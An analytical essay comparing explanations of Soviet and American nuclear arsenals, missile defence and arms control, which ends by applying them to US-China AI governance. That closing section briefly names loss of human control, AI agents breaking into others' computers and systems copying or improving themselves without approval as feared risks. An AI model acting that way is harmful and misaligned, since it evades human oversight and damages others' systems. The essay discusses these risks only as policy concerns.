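The weapons in the two arsenals became much more alike than the proportions in which each country held them. The United States began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Soviet Union followed within about five years. By 1990 the heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads, as did the newest American one, the MX. Both countries had also put long-range cruise missiles on bombers designed in the 1950s.

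The two arsenals also became more alike in accuracy. Soviet analysts calculated the power of a nuclear force from the yield, number and accuracy of its weapons, and gave accuracy particular weight. Kataev told Hines that, by their estimate, greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had followed the American lead in missile accuracy, cruise missiles, early warning and command systems, among other fields. Soviet silos, once far weaker than American ones, also became very strong.

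These similarities could reflect copying or a shared constraint, since any state that fears for its silos will strengthen them. The Soviet space shuttle, Buran, is a clearer case of copying. The Soviet Union built it over the objections of its own Defence Ministry, on the false assumption that the American Space Shuttle was a military system. But not every Soviet weapon followed an American one. Hines considers the mobile SS-20 a real Soviet breakthrough, and the Soviet Union also developed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck, without following an American model.

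### What stayed different

Geography and technology explain much of the Soviet reliance on land-based missiles. American submarines could sail straight into the open ocean, while most Soviet ones had to pass through waters that NATO watched. Soviet submarine missiles were also slow to improve. The older SS-N-6 and SS-N-8 were still counted as one warhead each in 1990, whereas the newer SS-N-20 carried ten. As the newer missiles arrived, the share of Soviet warheads at sea rose from about 20 to 27 per cent and the land-based share fell, as one would expect if technology had been holding the navy back.

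Technology was partly a matter of choice, though. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union had invested heavily in missile submarines in the 1950s, then cut back many of these programmes in the early 1960s to concentrate on land-based missiles. As late as the early 1970s, some commanders thought of nuclear weapons as a kind of super-artillery, which may have made a missile in a silo seem the natural choice. Belief therefore played a modest part in the difference between the two arsenals.

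In 1990 the Soviet Union had 321 mobile intercontinental missiles, 288 on trucks and 33 on trains, with 618 warheads in total, while the United States had none. A Soviet design bureau had proposed mobile missiles in the early 1960s because American weapons were becoming more accurate, but Soviet chemists had trouble with solid fuel, and Grechko opposed the idea. The Soviet Union also had a huge, thinly populated and closed territory in which to hide launchers. The United States already had submarine missiles that an enemy could not find. A missile truck in the Siberian forest served much the same purpose as a submarine in the Atlantic, so this difference in hardware is better evidence of a common constraint than the index suggests.

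Civil defence is harder to explain this way. The Soviet Union built shelters and stored food for survivors on a scale that the United States never approached. Both countries had the land and the concrete, and the Americans had more money. That leaves belief and political institutions. Soviet leaders had lived through an invasion that killed more than 20 million of their citizens, and a one-party state could order shelters without persuading voters to pay for them. The case for strategic culture is probably stronger here than for any other difference between the two postures.

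Soviet alert rates for bombers and submarines, however, were lower than one would expect from a military haunted by the surprise attack of 1941. Norris and Cochran explain that the Soviet side expected to have time to launch or disperse its bombers. This was less reckless than it sounds, because the land-based missiles carried most of the warheads and were on high alert.

### The factories

People Hines interviewed in Moscow gave another explanation, which neither side of the dispute had foreseen. They said the Soviet Union improved its weapons in response to American advances, but the number it built depended on the needs of the industry that made them.

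From 1965 the Soviet government divided weapons production among eight to ten ministries, each formally equal to the Defence Ministry. Brezhnev had risen through the arms industry and promoted men he knew from it. A Party department and a state body called the Military-Industrial Commission settled most questions about new weapons before the Defence Council met. When Ustinov, who had overseen the industry for the Party, became defence minister in 1976, officers felt they "had been taken over by the enemy". He moved the directorate that placed weapons orders out of the General Staff. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that Ustinov's chief of staff, Ogarkov, thought the military should decide how many weapons of each type it needed, while Ustinov thought the Party and industry should.

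The choice between two new missiles at the Yalta meeting of July 1969 showed how the system worked. The designer Vladimir Chelomei offered a missile with six warheads, which Hines identifies as the SS-19. Grechko and most of the uniformed military backed it. Mikhail Iangel, the head of a rival design bureau, offered one with four warheads and a better chance of surviving an attack, presumably the SS-17. Ustinov, Keldysh and most of the other chief designers preferred Iangel's missile. The officers paid little attention to anything in the presentations except the numbers. Brezhnev was annoyed that his subordinates had not settled the dispute themselves. He told Ustinov and Keldysh to draft a decision, and they recommended building both missiles.

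The Soviet Union had 150 SS-17s and 360 SS-19s at full strength, according to Norris and Cochran. Each design had a real strategic argument behind it, but the Soviet Union had both because Brezhnev would not disappoint the supporters of either one. An American analyst trying to work out what each missile was for would have assumed a military reason for having two.

General Nikolai Kravets, who spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces, complained that every designer eventually got his way, so that the country had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at once. But Hines, citing the same interview, gives the figure as 12 types in service in one chapter and 12 in development in another. Norris and Cochran list only 11 Soviet types for the whole period from 1960 to 1996, so Kravets must have been counting variants or unfinished projects. According to treaty data, which are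 more reliable, the Soviet Union had seven types of land-based intercontinental missile and six types of submarine missile in September 1990, while the United States had three of each.

Kalashnikov repeatedly proposed cutting the number of missile types to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment. Kataev described how Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a large missile plant, visited Ustinov to ask him to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what the army would do with them, Makarov asked how else he would feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles. According to one analyst from the Strategic Rocket Forces, studies in 1979 found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty. The navy at times had up to eight full sets of some missiles, when one and a half would have been enough.

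Industry was much less keen on novelty because new designs interrupted production. In the early 1980s the commander of the Northern Fleet shadowed an American fleet on manoeuvres and could not pick up any of its radio traffic. Kalashnikov then pressed for equipment to disguise Soviet naval signals in the same way, but the Ministry of Radio Industry resisted. The reformers won only after the chief Soviet arms negotiator argued that the equipment would strengthen his bargaining position.

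Officials could also adjust their estimates of the American threat to suit the production plan. Around 1971 Sergei Blagovolin, a young economist in Moscow, worked on a study which estimated that within a few months of mobilising, the United States could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. The figures were wildly unrealistic, but Blagovolin said that officials used them through the 1970s and 1980s to justify Soviet programmes. The Soviet Union was therefore responding partly to an estimate that suited its own industry, although an outside observer would have seen a response to American power.

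This explanation has two limitations. Until 1976 Grechko, a powerful military figure, also advocated large numbers. Quality and quantity also overlapped. By Norris and Cochran's count, Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,843 in 1974 to 9,553 in 1984, mainly because missiles with several warheads replaced missiles with one. The factories made the missiles, but the multiple warhead was an American idea, so much of the increase in quantity came from copying an American advance.

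### Services and contractors in the United States

American weapons had domestic causes too. In the 1950s the Air Force ordered the Titan missile from a second contractor in case its first missile, Atlas, failed. Both worked, and it deployed both. At the end of 1963 it had three versions of Atlas, two of Titan and the first Minuteman on alert together, close to the variety Kravets complained of. The Navy had its own missiles at sea. Each service had good strategic arguments for its weapons, and also had contractors and members of Congress who stood to gain from them.

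The main difference was that someone in Washington could refuse to build or keep a weapon. The Air Force took all its Atlas and Titan I missiles off alert between May 1964 and April 1965, when some were less than three years old. It reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles in April 1967 and stopped there. But cancellations did not always last. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, Reagan revived it in 1981, and the Air Force had 95 of them in 1990. The Soviet official best placed to refuse was Ustinov, who had spent his career on the weapons producers' side.

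Even in the United States, industry did more than supply what the military ordered. But American contractors had to persuade a service, a defence secretary and Congress, and do so in public, while Soviet ministries could decide among themselves.

### Reading doctrine from weapons

Some American analysts took the spare Soviet missiles for a reserve with which to reload silos and fight a prolonged nuclear war, and the American intelligence estimate of 1983 projected their number and purpose. The idea had some basis. Norris and Cochran note that Soviet crews apparently practised reloading silos, though they think it unlikely that anyone could have done this during a nuclear war. If Makarov's story is typical, many of the spares existed because a factory had to keep running.

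Battlefield nuclear missiles misled analysts in a similar way. Americans saw the Soviet build-up as a sign that Moscow was preparing limited nuclear options. According to Tsygichko, the General Staff officers who wrote the doctrine reported to the Central Committee that such weapons would halt a Soviet advance. He says the Committee rejected their findings and ordered the modernisation to go ahead, and the army received the missiles.

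Pipes's reading of the Soviet arsenal loses the most support. Garthoff's view of it as a reaction to American weapons is also weaker, because Hines concludes that the Soviets would have produced about as many weapons whatever the Americans built. The case for structural convergence loses some of its best evidence too, because engineers who copied an American warhead design did not need to share any American idea about deterrence.

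Even weapons with a clear military purpose could be interpreted in opposite ways. Keldysh and his allies had wanted stronger silos and mobile missiles for retaliation, but many American analysts took them as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. One senior strategist later admitted to Hines that this interpretation had appealed to him because he wanted the United States to prepare more seriously for nuclear war. He used the image of tough-minded Soviet planners to embarrass Americans who would not think about such a war.

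A state's weapons are better evidence of what it could not do than of what it intended to do. The Soviet Union kept its bombers off alert and most of its submarines in port, so it could not have counted on either to survive a surprise attack, whatever its doctrine said about retaliation. Analysts needed Soviet military lectures and exercises to learn how it intended to use the 6,612 warheads on its land-based missiles.

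## Parity, missile defence and arms control

In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson pressed the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to set a date for talks on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. Kosygin refused and defended the interceptors. In May 1972, however, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that almost entirely banned them. Soviet leaders could have had other reasons for signing, but the ABM Treaty seems to be the best evidence that the two governments had come to think alike about nuclear weapons, because a country without missile defences leaves its cities open to retaliation.

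### What Kosygin objected to

The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" when Robert McNamara explained to him over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. But Kosygin had already heard the argument in London that February, when the British prime minister and foreign secretary urged him to halt ABM development. According to American notes on the British record, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he said he fully understood that one side's defences stimulated the other to develop new offensive weapons, but he rejected the conclusion. He thought it misanthropic to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper, and believed that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences.

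*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, an official summary, records a further objection by Kosygin at Glassboro. He told Johnson that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the root of the trouble, and said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offence and defence together. McNamara and Johnson replied that they had always meant this. Two days later Kosygin added that he saw little hope of progress while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

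Only the first of these objections concerned beliefs about nuclear war. The talks on strategic arms that opened in November 1969 covered both offence and defence, as Kosygin had asked, so the Soviet Union could attend without changing its mind. But in 1972 it accepted terms close to those Kosygin had objected to in London, when he complained that money saved on defence would simply go into offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The accompanying agreement on offensive missiles was much looser.

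### Why Moscow accepted limits on defence

If nuclear learning was the cause, Soviet leaders really did change their minds. Emanuel Adler traced the idea of limiting defences to American strategists and scientists around 1960. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, American scientists presented the idea to Soviet colleagues in 1964. They argued that defences would not stop a determined attacker and would set off a race between offence and defence, and they proposed a treaty. Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, later helped to persuade the Soviet government.

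Scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial discussions of nuclear danger. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that such contacts sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet policy by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a September 1972 draft report on Pugwash, found in Millionshchikov's papers, that credits Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov was prominent in Pugwash and was reporting to his own Academy, so he had a strong incentive to overstate the movement's achievements.

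The scientists could reach Brezhnev through Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Brezhnev relied heavily on Keldysh, who opposed large investments in ABMs. Physicists could also answer technical objections to an agreement. In August 1967, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that there had been a long debate in Moscow and complained that opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute (National Security Archive, 1967).

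It is much harder to show that the scientists' advice decided the matter. Rani reviewed Evangelista's evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and rated the case for the scientists' influence on the government as weak but positive. Rani thought the leaders would have been about equally likely to agree to limits whether or not they found missile defence destabilising. The scientists were recommending a policy that the leaders already had other reasons to favour.

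Fear of losing a technological race was one such reason. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara (1967) warned against a large missile defence but announced a small one, directed at China. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted down an attempt to delay it. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet government almost certainly did not reach that decision in three days, but it had been watching the American programme move beyond a proposal.

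The Soviet system around Moscow ended up with 64 interceptors, half the number originally planned, and could not reliably tell warheads from decoys. In 1969 General V. I. Zemskov wrote in *Military Thought* that the nuclear balance might break down if one side built a highly effective missile defence while the other lagged far behind. Raymond Garthoff cites the article as evidence that Soviet officers understood the case against ABMs, but it is at least as good evidence that they feared being the side that lagged.

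Cost was another argument against missile defence. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American briefing for NATO, put the initial investment for various American systems at about 4 to 40 billion dollars, excluding the extra air defences and shelters that an effective system would need. Kosygin told the British that he did not want to develop ABMs because they were so expensive. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said at Glassboro that he was about to present a three-year budget, and that many people came to him for money and left thinking he had not understood them. But he was still defending ABMs in 1967 while complaining of their cost, so cost alone does not explain why Soviet policy changed afterwards.

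The timing fits the technological race best, because the main change by 1969 was in the American programme. But fear of falling behind can also lead a government to race harder, as the Soviet Union did with multiple warheads after the Americans had deployed them first. The scientists had told the Soviet government that even a much larger missile defence programme would fail, which helps to explain why it chose a treaty in that case. Learning probably shaped the Soviet response to a problem that American technology and Soviet budgets had created.

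After President Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in 1983, the physicist Roald Sagdeev led studies which recommended that the Soviet Union develop much cheaper countermeasures rather than copy it, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, also in Physics Today, recounts that the Committee of Soviet Scientists, to which Sagdeev belonged, wrote to remind American colleagues that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times (1986), an American said more bluntly that Moscow opposed SDI because it knew it was behind in the technology and feared years of exposure before it could catch up. Both explanations are plausible, and it suited the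 Soviet government to put forward the scientists' one.

### Words, plans and weapons, 1972 to 1991

Most of the agreements and declarations that followed changed only one or two of the factors relevant here, so grouping them together as steps towards a common view can be misleading.

| Step | Words | Plans | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, May 1972 | Both sides linked limits on defence to limits on offence | No known change | Missile defence nearly stopped, launcher numbers froze, warheads multiplied |
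| Brezhnev's Tula speech, January 1977 | Denied that Moscow sought superiority or a first strike | No known change as a result | No change |
| SALT II, June 1979 | Both sides accepted equal totals | No known change | Little change |
| Soviet no-first-use pledge, June 1982 | New in public | Matched an instruction of 1974 | No change |
| Geneva statement, November 1985 | Both leaders called nuclear war unwinnable and renounced superiority | Soviet doctrine accepted parity afterwards | No immediate change |
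| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Moscow accepted unequal cuts and inspection | Soviet planners lost a missile central to their plans for Europe | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles |
| START, July 1991 | Both sides accepted deep cuts in strategic forces | No clear change | Large cuts, mostly after the Soviet Union had dissolved |

SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze launchers for land-based missiles at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It also capped submarine launchers, at 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. It did not limit bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the number of warheads a missile could carry. Neither country had to give up anything it was determined to build, so the agreement is poor evidence that they shared an idea of how large a nuclear force was enough.

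SALT II did more to establish parity as a principle. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and kept 308 heavy missiles of a kind the United States did not have. The treaty of 1979 would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 launchers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments said they would respect it anyway, but in 1986 Reagan announced that the United States no longer felt bound by it.

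The Tula speech is the clearest case of Soviet rhetoric changing without a change in weapons policy. In it, Brezhnev called it absurd to suggest that his country was striving for superiority. But Vitalii Tsygichko, a former General Staff modeller, told Hines that when the Soviet Union reached parity in the early 1970s, its political leaders set out to go beyond it, with the backing of the commission that ran the arms industry. The Soviet Union kept deploying large missiles with many warheads for years after the speech.

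The Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982 only made public what the Central Committee had told the armed forces eight years earlier. The Soviet Union gave up little by making it, because it had the stronger conventional forces in Europe. NATO, whose conventional forces were weaker, refused to match the pledge. Since each side took the position that suited its army, the difference is little evidence of how either viewed nuclear weapons.

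The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty quickly reduced both arsenals. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. The Soviet total included the SS-20. General Gelii Batenin told Hines that the General Staff had meant this missile to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first, so that the Soviet army could exploit its conventional advantage behind a nuclear "shield". Some Soviet planners thought this advantage peaked in 1987, the year their government signed the treaty. A change in military thinking therefore does not explain the treaty very well, since the political leaders gave up a weapon that their own planners valued.

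START limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, under the treaty's counting rules, 6,000 warheads. It also halved the number of heavy Soviet missiles, which American officials had been trying to reduce since the early 1970s. By the time it came into force in December 1994, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia could not have afforded to maintain the old arsenal. The treaty's terms show what Gorbachev's government was ready to accept in 1991, but the cuts that followed were not due to the treaty alone.

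### Superiority, parity and vulnerability

In interviews with Hines, Danilevich said the Soviet Union had striven for superiority, "just as the U.S." did, though more in numbers than in quality, and Aleksei Kalashnikov, of the Strategic Rocket Forces, thought it had achieved it in some areas. Tsygichko told Hines that the Soviet Union officially adopted the concept of parity only after 1985.

Hines concludes that Soviet strategists wanted superiority for security, not for victory. They did not think parity could last, because any advance in accuracy might upset it and the side that stopped competing would soon be behind. They could imagine a stable balance only if the Soviet Union was clearly ahead. This reasoning is close to Waltz's account of competition and quite unlike what Jervis expected from states that could already destroy each other.

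Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had never embraced vulnerability as desirable. According to Tsygichko, Soviet strategists had never even studied mutual assured destruction as a condition they might accept. Danilevich also regarded mutual assured destruction as only a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that the order to retaliate would arrive or that the missiles would work. He said that if war were arithmetic, one side could count its weapons and invite the other to surrender. These doubts were reasonable, given how few missiles Kalashnikov expected to survive an attack.

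Soviet strategists recognised that each side could retaliate and do unacceptable damage. General Vladimir Dvorkin, of the rocket forces' research institute, explained that Soviet officers did not use the word "deterrence" for their own doctrine. They spoke of "not allowing" the Americans to believe that they could attack without suffering a devastating reply, or that they were secure enough to do as they liked in Europe. Dvorkin recited the formula so wearily that Hines took it to be common among Soviet nuclear specialists. It amounts to deterrence meant to protect Soviet influence abroad as well as the Soviet Union itself.

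Senior American officials had disagreed while in office about how Soviet leaders viewed parity. Harold Brown believed that Soviet leaders accepted it, because an advantage in one kind of weapon offset a disadvantage in another. James Schlesinger thought they had gone beyond it by acquiring missiles that could destroy American silos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, whose view was closest to the Soviet testimony, thought they saw the relationship as one in which one side or the other was always moving ahead.

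Garthoff argued that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence and no longer sought superiority. Hines attributes his disagreement with Garthoff to their different sources, since Garthoff relied on open publications and on talks with Soviet diplomats during the SALT negotiations. Those diplomats used the ordinary Russian word for deterrence, unlike Dvorkin's colleagues, so the two men may have been hearing from different parts of the Soviet government.

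Garthoff's evidence was stronger than this suggests. He was in the American delegation when the talks opened in November 1969, and he reported that the Soviet side read out a statement prepared in Moscow. It accepted that a country struck first could still retaliate with devastating force, so starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. The Soviets said this privately to the other government, before there was any treaty to defend. But a delegation that wanted the Americans to stop building weapons would have said the same thing. Garthoff replied to critics that Soviet leaders could recognise mutual deterrence as a fact without adopting the American theory about it. The interviews are consistent with that claim, but not with his claim that Soviet leaders had given up the goal of superiority.

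Brendan Green and Austin Long reopened the question in their 2017 article "The MAD Who Wasn't There". Using Soviet and Warsaw Pact sources that had become available since the Cold War, they argued that Soviet leaders were very sensitive to changes in the nuclear balance and were not confident that they could preserve a secure second strike indefinitely. American missiles were becoming more accurate, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, and the Soviet command system was vulnerable to a sudden attack. Green and Long consider these fears a reasonable response to real American capabilities.

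This goes further than Hines did. If Soviet leaders doubted that mutual assured destruction would last, they cannot have built their policy on it, and the structural argument loses the shared condition it starts from. But culture does not easily explain their behaviour either, because any government in their position would have worried about the same submarines and missiles. One difficulty with Green and Long's argument is that officials asking for money tend to stress what might go wrong. Soviet leaders were cautious in crises, and a small chance of retaliation by a few hundred warheads may have been enough to keep them so.

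### Whether the United States accepted vulnerability

Most American governments did not accept vulnerability either, if accepting it means thinking it desirable. In late 1967 the Pentagon announced the name of its new missile defence, Sentinel, and said in the same statement that the United States could absorb any surprise attack and still destroy the attacker (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). McNamara was willing to tolerate the threat of Soviet retaliation but apparently not of Chinese retaliation, though China had far fewer weapons.

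Nixon turned Sentinel into Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. Paul Nitze, later a member of Team B, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (1987) that he had set up a committee with the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter to campaign for Safeguard. The system survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. Much of the opposition came from people who did not want interceptors near their homes or doubted that they would work, and neither objection depended on a belief in mutual vulnerability.

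Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the ABM Treaty was signed, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer, 1986* (1986) that the Chiefs' main worries were that the Soviet Union would not comply and that the United States would not build the defence of Washington that the treaty allowed. The United States never built that defence. It finished one site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow.

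For about ten years, the United States came closer than the Soviet Union to leaving itself undefended, but it did not show the same restraint with its offensive forces. *Analysis of Superpower Nuclear Strategy* (Pennie, 1990) notes that both countries had accepted parity and assured destruction as governing conditions by the late 1960s, yet each kept adding weapons. The number of American warheads that could survive a Soviet first strike rose fivefold between 1970 and 1986. Even Nixon's standard of "sufficiency" was partly competitive, since it required that the Soviet Union be unable to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than it would itself suffer (Pietrzyk, 1986, *The Decline of Arms Control*). When Reagan called for a missile shield in 1983, he rejected vulnerability more openly than any Soviet leader of the period.

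The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty required such radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards. American officials suspected that the radar would guide interceptors. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989, and its own officials said the site was chosen because building farther north was expensive. The episode shows that Soviet officials took the treaty lightly when it was inconvenient, but it does not establish that Moscow was preparing a national defence to escape vulnerability.

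The two governments did become alike in one respect, as one would expect of competitors. Both recognised that they could not prevent retaliation, and both kept trying to reduce it. This is evidence against the version of the culture argument in which only Soviet officials rejected vulnerability. It is also evidence against the prediction that rivals who can destroy each other will settle for being able to retaliate.

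### Gorbachev

Neither argument predicted what happened after March 1985. The strategic culture argument implied that beliefs would persist. The structural argument implied that they would change when the weapons or the balance did, but neither changed much between 1985 and 1987, when the Soviet Union had more strategic warheads than ever.

Economic weakness gave any Soviet leader a reason to seek relief, but it did not determine what he would give up for it. In hindsight, Gorbachev's concessions have a possible structural explanation, since the Soviet economy had been losing ground to the American one since the 1970s. His predecessors faced the same decline, yet under Iurii Andropov the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first new American missiles reached Europe.

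Gorbachev made major concessions on arms control. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on enormous cuts to their nuclear arsenals, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev dropped this condition for intermediate-range missiles, and the INF Treaty followed. He also accepted inspectors on Soviet territory, which earlier leaders had regarded as licensed spying.

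Some of the ideas came from outside the government. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Soviet scientists in Moscow that they had the argument backwards when they said SDI made disarmament impossible. If disarmament went ahead, he said, Congress would lose interest in SDI. Evangelista uses the exchange to show how scientists tried to influence the other side's politics. Stone's advice resembles what Gorbachev did in 1987, though other advisers were telling him much the same by then. Earlier leaders could have had such advice too, and Gorbachev differed from them mainly in wanting to hear it.

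Most of the change in Soviet beliefs and war plans came before Gorbachev, under leaders who went on building missiles. The instruction against first use dated from 1974, Brezhnev had renounced preemption in 1980, and Soviet officers had lost their belief in victory by about 1981. The official acceptance of parity, the inspections and the destruction of weapons came only after Gorbachev took power. A different general secretary might well have kept the plans and arsenal of 1984 for another decade, and an analyst in 1984 would have had no good reason to expect anything else.

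### After New START

Most of these treaties have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, as The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good* notes. START expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, came into force in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the maximum it allowed. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the limits.

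In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing, and New START ended on 5 February 2026. Trump said he would rather have a new and better treaty than an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The treaty's end left no binding limit on either country's strategic weapons and no inspections or data exchanges to show what the other was doing. Earlier gaps between treaties included the 14 months between START and New START, but in that case the two governments were already negotiating the next treaty.

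The two countries have also swapped positions on missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a system to defend the whole United States against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller powers. That May Russia and China jointly condemned the project as destabilising, using much the same argument that McNamara had made to Kosygin against missile defences in 1967.

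## Which argument better predicts how rival states treat AI risk

The United States and China are competing over a technology that both governments call dangerous, and in September 2026 they began formal talks about it without agreeing to any limits. Washington and Moscow were in a similar position in 1969, when they opened the talks that led to the ABM Treaty. AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence through misuse, accident, loss of human control or military use. So far the convergence argument has better predicted which catastrophes the two governments say they fear, while the culture argument has better predicted how each controls the companies that build the systems. The two governments have published too little about military use to test either argument there.

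### Predictions for Washington and Beijing

To avoid the circularity that Johnston criticised, an analyst needs evidence of Chinese beliefs from before the AI rules. Such evidence is easy to find. The Communist Party had censored newspapers, broadcasting and the internet long before chatbots existed, and it gave the leading role in regulating them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already policed online content. American governments had mostly let internet companies launch products without permission and left the courts to deal with any harm. If these habits last, Chinese regulators will probably worry first about political content and social order and check systems before release, while American officials will probably rely more on companies' promises.

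The culture argument predicts that the two countries will differ, but it gives no clear prediction about how much each military will hand over to machines. The Party insists on controlling the army, which could make it reluctant to let software decide anything important. The same insistence could also make software attractive, because a program written at headquarters may carry out orders more reliably than a distant officer.

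The convergence argument predicts that the United States and China will adopt similar rules only once they have similar capabilities and have suffered similar incidents. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers is as much trouble for one country as for the other, so both governments should end up testing for the same dangers, making companies report accidents and keeping human approval for the gravest decisions. Three or four years should be enough, since rules don't have to be manufactured. The Soviet General Staff took about four years to go from rejecting limited nuclear war to rehearsing it.

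Hines's interviewees attributed much of the Soviet arsenal to the needs of the factories. The equivalent for AI is that developers' interests shape policy in both countries, and that governments write only rules their leading companies can accept.

| Question | Culture predicts | Convergence predicts | Industry predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks rank first | China puts political content and social order first; the United States puts foreign rivals first | Both put cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control first | Both put first whatever threatens sales |
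| Who controls developers | Chinese officials check systems before release; American companies largely police themselves | Both require testing and incident reports | Both leave leading developers alone where rules would be costly |
| How much machines decide | A lasting difference, in a direction the argument leaves open | Both keep human approval for the gravest decisions and automate where speed matters | Both buy what developers have to sell |
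| Evidence against | Either country's approach changes sharply within a few years, or the two become alike | Rules stay apart for years after capabilities and incidents become similar | A government repeatedly imposes rules that its leading companies oppose |

### Which dangers come first

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published AI plans within days of each other. According to Just Security, the American plan aimed to "achieve global dominance" by backing private companies, building infrastructure and exporting American systems, and openly treated China as an adversary. The Chinese plan offered thirteen recommendations on global governance, including more digital infrastructure and forums for international dialogue. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says Chinese officials generally talk less about a race and more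 about cooperation and ethical pluralism, and attributes this to a mixture of real ideology and diplomatic strategy.

Each country's position in the competition explains much of the seemingly cultural contrast between American and Chinese approaches to AI governance. The United States has a lead to protect, while China, which is behind, gains from shared infrastructure and open forums. In 1982 Moscow and NATO likewise took the positions on first use of nuclear weapons that suited their armies. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* finds the same motives, "control, legitimacy, and influence", behind both styles of governance. The cultural explanation would be much stronger if China caught up and its officials still called for sharing and openness.

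The two governments describe AI's worst dangers in much the same terms. The American plan called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, Chinese standards officials issued version 2.0 of the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control and help with the same kinds of weapons among its risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks even as they split over standards and priorities. It also cites a frontier risk framework in the United Arab Emirates and laws in Brazil and South Korea.

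Those examples fit the structural argument less well than they seem to, because Brazil and the Emirates are not building systems as capable as the American ones. Their governments probably learned of the dangers from other people's research rather than their own experience, which is closer to what Nye called learning than to a common constraint. China has had similar opportunities to learn. American, Chinese and other scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, and in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, and it is just as hard to show that they changed any government's mind.

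A government can list a danger without acting on it, so its binding rules are better evidence of its priorities. By that standard, China puts social harms first, as the culture argument predicts. Its rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, govern chatbots that imitate a person and form emotional ties with users. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. The framework that deals with loss of control sets no such deadline for Chinese companies.

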